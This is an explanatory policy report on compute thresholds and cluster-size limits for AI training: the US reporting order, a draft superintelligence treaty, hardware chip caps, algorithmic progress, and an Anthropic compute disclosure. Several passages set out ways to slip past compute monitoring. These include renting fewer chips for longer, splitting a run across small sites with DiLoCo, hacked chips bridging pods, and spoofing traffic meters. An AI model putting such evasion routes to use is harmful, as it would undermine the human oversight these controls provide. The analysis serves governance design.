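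Epoch AI's main doubt is whether a network can attract enough hardware. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network would pass 10^25 FLOP in 48 days and 10^26 in 16 months, but Folding@home's computers simulated proteins and didn't have to exchange gradients, as they would in training. A decentralised network can attract a lot of money when participants earn something from it. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which Epoch AI considers enough for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

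Training networks are still far smaller. Epoch AI put the one behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. Its batch sizes imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would make the network nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Covenant-72B also had trouble finding participants, even though it paid them. Templar planned in *Checkpoint One* to train on at least 1.2 trillion tokens, and Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because fewer people took part than they expected. Pluralis turned most applicants away, but requests to join came from only 612 internet addresses.

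Companies that can afford 10^26 FLOP have little reason to train this way, since their own data centres are more efficient. A network of smaller firms and enthusiasts could plausibly reach 10^25 FLOP within a few years, most likely on data-centre chips like those used to train Covenant-72B. Reaching 10^26 on gaming cards in homes would take several hundred times as many machines as people have ever offered for a Pluralis run. It would also require keeping all those machines in use, which no one has yet shown how to do at that scale.

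## How have rules turned FLOP thresholds into cluster-size limits?

A US executive order required owners to report computing clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. A draft treaty would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under international monitoring. The two limits differ by a factor of about 6,300, mainly because they correspond to different amounts of training compute and different run lengths.

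### The US limit of 10^20 FLOP/s

President Biden's order of October 2023, which set the 10^26 threshold for models, also required owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The requirement covers machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) (Federal Register, 2023). Two machines count as connected if a chain of these links joins them. The requirement applies if the machines together have a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 whole-number or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

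A theoretical maximum is a peak rate, but the order doesn't name a number format. The number of chips that reach 10^20 FLOP/s depends heavily on that choice:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,710 | 2,860 |

xAI's first 100,000 H100s in Memphis had a peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in BF16, just under the limit, and 2 × 10^20 in FP8, twice the limit. Since developers do train in FP8, the FP8 count is the more natural reading of a maximum "for training AI". By the same reasoning FP4 would count today, and fewer than 3,000 Rubins would reach the limit.

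A cluster running at a full 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation it takes 29 days. At the same utilisation, a cluster one-third the size, about 33,700 H100s by the BF16 rating, takes 87 days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. If clusters are measured by the FP8 rating instead, one with just under 50,500 H100s also falls below the reporting threshold, and it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days by training in BF16.

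The developer still had to report any model above 10^26 FLOP, whatever the size of the cluster. But a regulator checking those reports against a list of clusters would have had an incomplete list. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, a separate clause on foreign customers of American cloud companies covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s. A customer could have avoided the clause by renting a third as many chips for three times as long.

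In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include clusters a company planned to acquire within six months. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) kept the 10^20 figure but specified a peak rate "without sparsity". It also counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as chip makers do. Each clarification removed a possible twofold error, but the draft still didn't name a number format. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over its thresholds for models and clusters.

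The draft also dropped the single-data-centre condition and raised the required network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s. By the BF16 rating, two buildings with 60,000 H100s each would be under the limit separately but over it together if a fast enough link joined them. They might still be able to train one model over a slower link. At 300 Gbit/s, sending the gradients of the earlier 650-billion-parameter example takes 35 seconds, too slow for ordinary data parallelism with an update every 11 seconds. If the buildings used a method like DiLoCo and exchanged changes once every 100 updates, sending them would take about 3% of the training time.

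The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was proposed but never finalized. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on three months later.

### The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers want to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the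 political will doesn't exist yet.

The treaty would cover any group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 1,280 GB). Chips would count as one group if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 Gbit/s connect their servers, or if they work together over any network. Each country would have to register the location, type, number and serial numbers of these chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The chips would also have to be kept in declared facilities open to inspectors.

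In the reference case, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate they would need 50 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 and 500 years to reach 10^26, so the limit is far lower than enforcing either threshold would require. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit their own thresholds. With FP8 and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic", 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore do a small run that should have been monitored, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

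They also considered how small a cluster inspectors could find. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they suggest the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

One reason to set a lower limit is that small groups of chips can train a model together. The memory limit is meant to prevent this, but 1,280 GB is enough for a model with 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, and a run of 10^24 FLOP at 40 tokens per parameter trains a model with only about 65 billion. If 21 sites with 16 H100s each used a method like DiLoCo and kept utilisation at 40%, they could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The treaty would count them as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together. Covenant-72B's developers have already done about half as much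 training this way, with eight B200s per site, one more than the treaty allows.

### Would ordinary users be affected?

A limit this low could burden people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, but Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. They add that nobody would cross the limit by owning a few old games consoles, and that 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

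This is convincing for people at home, who would need about 40 RTX 5090s to reach the memory limit, but less so for old data-centre chips. The cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues built would cost about $22,000 at 2026 prices, and it exceeds the treaty's limits for both computing capacity and memory. The definition also includes chips that are merely in the same place, and can include hardware that wasn't designed for AI, so read literally it could cover a gaming café.

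Universities and small companies would bear more of the burden than individuals. A department with three eight-chip H100 servers would have to open its server room to inspectors or move the machines to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. A hospital that keeps its computing in-house to protect patients' records would find it harder.

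### Capping the number of linked chips

A cluster limit could also be built into the hardware, so that chips refuse to work in larger groups. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. In a "fixed set", chips have fast links only to the other chips in their group, called a pod, and very slow links to everything else. This makes it harder to replace broken chips. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and accepts only a limited number of them, which a regulator can change. In both designs, a few hacked chips could pass gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate.

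To derive a cap from a FLOP limit, a regulator can use the usual chip formula with the longest run a developer might attempt:

cap = FLOP limit ÷ (peak rate × longest run in seconds × utilisation)

For 10^25 FLOP and a nine-month run, the reference utilisation of 40% gives 10^25 ÷ (989 trillion × 23.3 million × 0.4), or about 1,080 H100s. The table also shows the cap for a skilled developer who would reach 50% utilisation in BF16 but trains 1.5 times faster by using FP8.

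| Longest run | 10^25, reference | 10^25, skilled | 10^26, reference | 10^26, skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3,250 | 1,730 | 32,500 | 17,300 |
| 270 days | 1,080 | 580 | 10,800 | 5,780 |
| 2 years | 400 | 210 | 4,010 | 2,140 |

The published designs start from a different question, namely how many chips a company needs to run a finished model for its customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, choose pods of 128 H100s because Meta used groups of that size for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining. In the reference case, one such pod would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the pod size leaves a wide margin. The harder problem is to stop many pods from training together. Scher and Thiergart estimate how slow the links between them must be:

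1. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction.
2. A developer might compress the gradients 100-fold and exchange them a hundredth as often, which reduces the traffic to 13.1 MB per second.
3. Slowing that run 100-fold requires a limit of about 0.13 MB per second, or roughly 1 Mbit/s.
4. Running the finished model takes at most about 0.085 MB per second, so it still fits.

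At 1 Mbit/s, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so operators would need supervised exceptions for large transfers. Scher and Thiergart present the figures only as an illustration.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, found that no enforced limit of this kind existed, and found no quantitative analysis of which limits would block frontier training without harming other high-performance computing. In July, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested a software version on four A100s in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text generation sent about 0.01 MB and image generation up to 0.7 MB. Training with DiLoCo and synchronising every 500 steps cut total traffic about 100-fold, but bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second still made the training detectable.

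Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second, which would slow the compressed Llama run described above by a factor of about 13 instead of 100. They call their software "trivially spoofable" because the monitored company controls the machines that measure the traffic. They also leave open whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning. It might not, since most of the chips generate rollouts, which looks much like serving customers.

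Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser design, which allows a rack of 72 GB200 chips 125 MB per second. That limit alone would not slow the compressed Llama run, which is nearly four times the European threshold. The company aims only to block models about ten times larger than today's largest. Training one would take more memory than a single rack has. An AI-generated appendix estimates that 10^27 FLOP would normally take about 440 racks for three months at 40% utilisation. The peak rate it uses is twice the GB200's dense FP8 rate, so it probably includes sparsity. Using the dense rate gives about 890 racks.

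Better distributed training would weaken all these caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says such caps would probably bring modest benefits in the near term, but that these benefits may shrink rapidly as training needs less communication.

### Choosing the assumptions

The order doesn't explain how its drafters chose 10^20 FLOP/s, but a cluster with that capacity would perform 10^26 FLOP in 11.6 days at full speed. The table compares this with the assumptions behind the treaty and the reference case.

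| | US order | Draft treaty | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | 16 H100s | 32,500 H100s |
| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Number format | Not stated | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilisation | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Run length | 11.6 days | 2 years | 90 days |

Half of an H100's FP8 peak equals its full BF16 peak, so both rules are based on the same speed per chip if the order's limit is read in BF16. The 6,300-fold difference comes entirely from the treaty's training limit, which is a hundredth of the order's, and its assumed training run, which is 63 times as long.

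An inspector can look up a chip's peak rate but can't see the speed it achieves in training, so it makes sense to write the limit as a peak rate and allow for utilisation when choosing the number. The treaty's limit is in practice a peak rate, because it calculates "effective computing capacity" by adding up the chips' peak ratings.

Deciding what counts as one cluster is harder, since a developer can split a run between buildings. A test based on network speed covers sites with fast links but misses those that train over slow connections. The treaty's test of whether chips work together covers both, but inspectors would need logs or informants to apply it. Counting all the chips one company controls, wherever they are, would be easier to check against sales records, but it would also cover companies that never use their chips for a single large run.

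The assumed run length has to allow for developers who would train for longer to avoid the rule. To cover a skilled developer who trains for nine months, a cluster-size limit based on 10^26 FLOP would have to start at about 5,800 H100s, or 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s in FP8. That is about a ninth of the limit in the US order.

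## How many chips does a frontier model need as training becomes more efficient?

A limit of 5,800 H100s keeps even a skilled developer below 10^26 FLOP for nine months. But better model designs, data and training techniques let the same cluster produce a more capable model each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. Epoch AI has used a factor of 3, with a range of 2 to 6.

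### What a factor of three does to the chip count

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, which requires 32,500 H100s in the reference case. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to match that model in later years.

| Years later | FLOP at 3x a year | H100s at 2x | H100s at 3x | H100s at 6x | Rubins at 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,500 | 32,500 | 32,500 | 8,040 |
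| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 16,300 | 10,800 | 5,420 | 2,680 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8,130 | 3,610 | 900 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4,060 | 1,200 | 150 | 300 |

If training efficiency improves 3x a year, about 3,600 H100s would be enough after two years, or 890 Rubins, which fit in 13 racks. With the estimated FP8 speed-up, six racks of Rubins would be enough. Because yearly gains compound, the slow and fast ends of Epoch AI's range, 2x and 6x a year, differ by a factor of 3 after one year and 27 after three. At 3x, the compute needed falls from the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to the European threshold of 10^25 in 25 months. This takes 40 months at 2x and 15 months at 6x.

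The cost of training a model to a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, so if training efficiency triples each year, the cost falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, renting enough computing to match today's 10^26 FLOP model would cost about $8.5 million in two years, down from $140 million now.

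These figures are for matching an existing model. Leading developers normally use the savings to train a better one, and their largest runs keep growing. If those runs grow fourfold a year, the largest run in two years will use 16 times as much compute as today's largest, while matching the model from today's largest run will take a ninth as much. The number of chips a frontier model needs therefore rises every year if "frontier" means the best model of the day, and falls if it means a fixed level of ability.

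### How researchers measure it

The basic method is to find two equally able models from different years and compare their training compute. If the older one took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one released a year later took 3 × 10^25, the efficiency gain is a factor of 3. It is hard to tell whether two models are equally able, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years and models from different periods have often taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many benchmarks to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale, so that even models with no tests in common can be compared.

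Researchers can also compare pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with compute. But as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses any progress there. That progress can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, new post-training techniques let OpenAI's GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

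The 3x figure may be out of date. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. On these lines the loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Algorithmic progress may not have sped up sevenfold, because larger training runs or more training data resembling OpenAI's code would also lower the loss.

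*My picture of the present in AI* informally guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. This is hard to reconcile with the usual figures for algorithmic progress and compute growth. If the rest came from training compute growing fourfold a year, even a 60% share would require algorithms to improve about eightfold a year, which is above Epoch AI's range. If algorithms improved threefold a year instead, training compute could be growing only about twofold.

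Some methods help large runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. He concludes that the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on how a company measures it, and guesses that most companies compare methods every few months, which would keep the distortion small. This scale dependence matters more for someone trying to match a frontier model on a much smaller cluster. They would get less benefit from the same methods, so the 3,600 H100s in the table may be too few.

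### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家, he said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

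The figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed this in a reply on X. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic counted only pretraining and left out a large second stage.

McCandlish didn't name the exceptions. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI companies' training compute, guesses that they are Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.0 possibly is too. He also corrects backslashN for applying the statement to Anthropic's frontier models in general. The statement was about "most of the Claude models", so the most capable ones could be well above 10^26 FLOP.

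In the reference case, a model below 10^26 FLOP needs fewer than 32,500 H100s, 14,300 B200s or 48,200 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. But that assumes a dense model and no reinforcement learning. If Anthropic trained a mixture-of-experts model at 30% utilisation and spent half the chip-time on reinforcement learning at 7.5% utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 69,000 H100s. The disclosure therefore limits the amount of training compute much more tightly than the number of chips.

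Anthropic had enough chips for far larger runs. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2s at the Indiana campus could have performed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. An inspector who counted them and assumed they were all training one model would have overestimated the training compute of most of the year's Claude models by a factor of at least 15.

The total may also leave out training that contributed to these models. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of Mythos. If so, some of its ability came from a much larger training run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Mythos would count as a parent model and its compute would be excluded from the total. McCandlish's figure would then be correct but would understate the compute needed to build such a model from scratch.

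### Where the outside estimates went wrong

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he cut his compute estimate to a quarter of that figure and his chip estimate to half.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
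| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Pretraining compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The arithmetic in both versions is consistent, so the error was in the assumptions. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s in FP8 perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, close to the 3.0 × 10^26 calculated from the parameters and tokens. For 25,000 H100s in BF16, the two figures are 7.7 × 10^25 and 7.3 × 10^25.

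The number format accounts for half of the correction on a logarithmic scale. Nesov had assumed FP8 because Nvidia designed Rubin to be especially fast in that format. Switching to BF16 at the same utilisation halves the FLOP, but 50,000 H100s would still perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so he also halved the number of chips. That meant a smaller model, which should cost less to run. To stay consistent with his view of Anthropic's profit margins, he lowered his estimate of how efficiently the company uses its chips to serve customers from 60–70% to perhaps 40%.

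The disclosure doesn't show which of these assumptions were wrong. Training utilisation alone could explain much of the error. Forty per cent of the FP8 peak equals 80% of the BF16 peak, which no large published run has come close to. DeepSeek-V3, which trained mostly in FP8, achieved 17% of its FP8 peak. If Anthropic had used 50,000 H100s at an average of 26% of the BF16 peak, a normal figure for a mixture-of-experts model, 90 days of training would have come to 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's original chip count could therefore be nearly right for a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP. He adjusted the revised estimate to fit the disclosure, so their agreement isn't evidence for 25,000 chips.

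Estimates for the largest models are still unchecked. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. That would require 325,000 H100s in the reference case. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 in an example, which would require 97,500 H100s. The disclosure contradicts neither figure if Mythos is one of the exceptions, but it is a reason to distrust estimates based on how many chips a company has.

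Nesov still expects much larger runs. He says Anthropic has delayed its next big pretraining run until January 2027, and he cut his estimate for it from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even the lower figure is 15 times the American threshold.

### How long does a cluster limit last?

backslashN's worry was that monitoring under agreements such as Plan A would miss clusters large enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, draws a narrower conclusion. Secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long. The algorithmic advances that developers share under Plan A would also help the secret projects.

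Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying capabilities need. He guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of 3. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP without them, matching it with them would still take 10^26 FLOP. A secret project would need 32,500 H100s for 90 days, which is hard to hide.

That protection is temporary if training keeps becoming more efficient. To keep a developer from matching the same model, a limit of 5,800 H100s would have to fall to about 640 after two years if efficiency improves 3x a year, or to about 160 if it improves 6x a year. At 3x a year, the limit would reach the draft treaty's 16 H100s in a little over five years. The limit would not have to fall as fast if developers kept their methods secret, because outsiders can use only the methods they know about.

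Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, with probably less than half used by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta. The remaining 10 million or more would make about 300 clusters of 32,500 H100s or 2,800 clusters of 3,600, so an inspector would have many more places to watch if training needed only the smaller number of chips. These counts are upper limits, because most of the chips are busy with other work and many are in small groups.

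### Should the threshold be 10^25 or 10^26?

Anthropic supported California's 10^26 threshold as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold alone misses capable models, and says it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data, so this comparison is only its own judgement, but the disclosure shows that the change would bring many of its own models under the rules.

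David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the draft bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In his October post, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., he allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he returned to the subject on 30 November. According to the article, leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, so the rules would favour established companies.

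Four days later, the disclosure weakened the first part of this argument. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. The largest runs may well be near 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, but a threshold close to that would miss these smaller models.

Whether the rules would burden small firms, as Sacks fears, depends more on the test of company size than on FLOP. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to companies above its revenue or spending limits, so a start-up that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP for $14 million would be exempt. Sacks said the bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley. More companies will pass those limits as the industry grows, even though Anthropic would adjust the revenue limit for inflation, but companies of that size can afford a compliance team.

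The size test can also miss companies with capable models. When matching a 10^26 FLOP model costs $8.5 million, a company far too small to be covered could do it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes regulating large developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or their uses. Such a rule wouldn't need updating as training becomes more efficient, and would have covered Anthropic however much compute it used to train its models, but it would still miss small companies with capable models.

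Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Anthropic suggests a capability threshold for later and proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes testing, outside evaluators with access inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

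Pretraining loss is one possible measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit would account for better pretraining methods. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's published loss figures are measured on its own private code, so other companies can't test their models on the same text.

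Compute is still useful as a first filter because developers know it before training begins. For that purpose, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a size test has a stronger case than 10^26 FLOP alone, if the duties for less capable models are light.

### How many models will each threshold cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will have released above each compute threshold. It projects that total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year, assumes that 30–40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

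| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These forecasts imply that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover three times as many models as one of 10^26 at the end of 2026, but only twice as many at the end of 2028. The counts are worldwide and include companies of every size, so a law that applies only to companies above a certain size would cover far fewer models.

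Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. By 2030 it expected 235, with a range of 61 to 528. The low scenario assumes spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and the high scenario assumes it reaches $1 trillion. Epoch AI counts all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model, so a regulator who registers each version separately would count more models.

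The two forecasts agree closely for the end of 2026, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also date from spring 2025. If other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic, the forecasts for 10^26 are probably too high.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That is close to the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold to identify. A moving threshold would also keep a regulator's workload steady.

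A threshold tied to the largest training run rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it would rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the new threshold. A rising threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to monitor the most advanced models, but a regulator worried about a fixed capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, needs one that falls.
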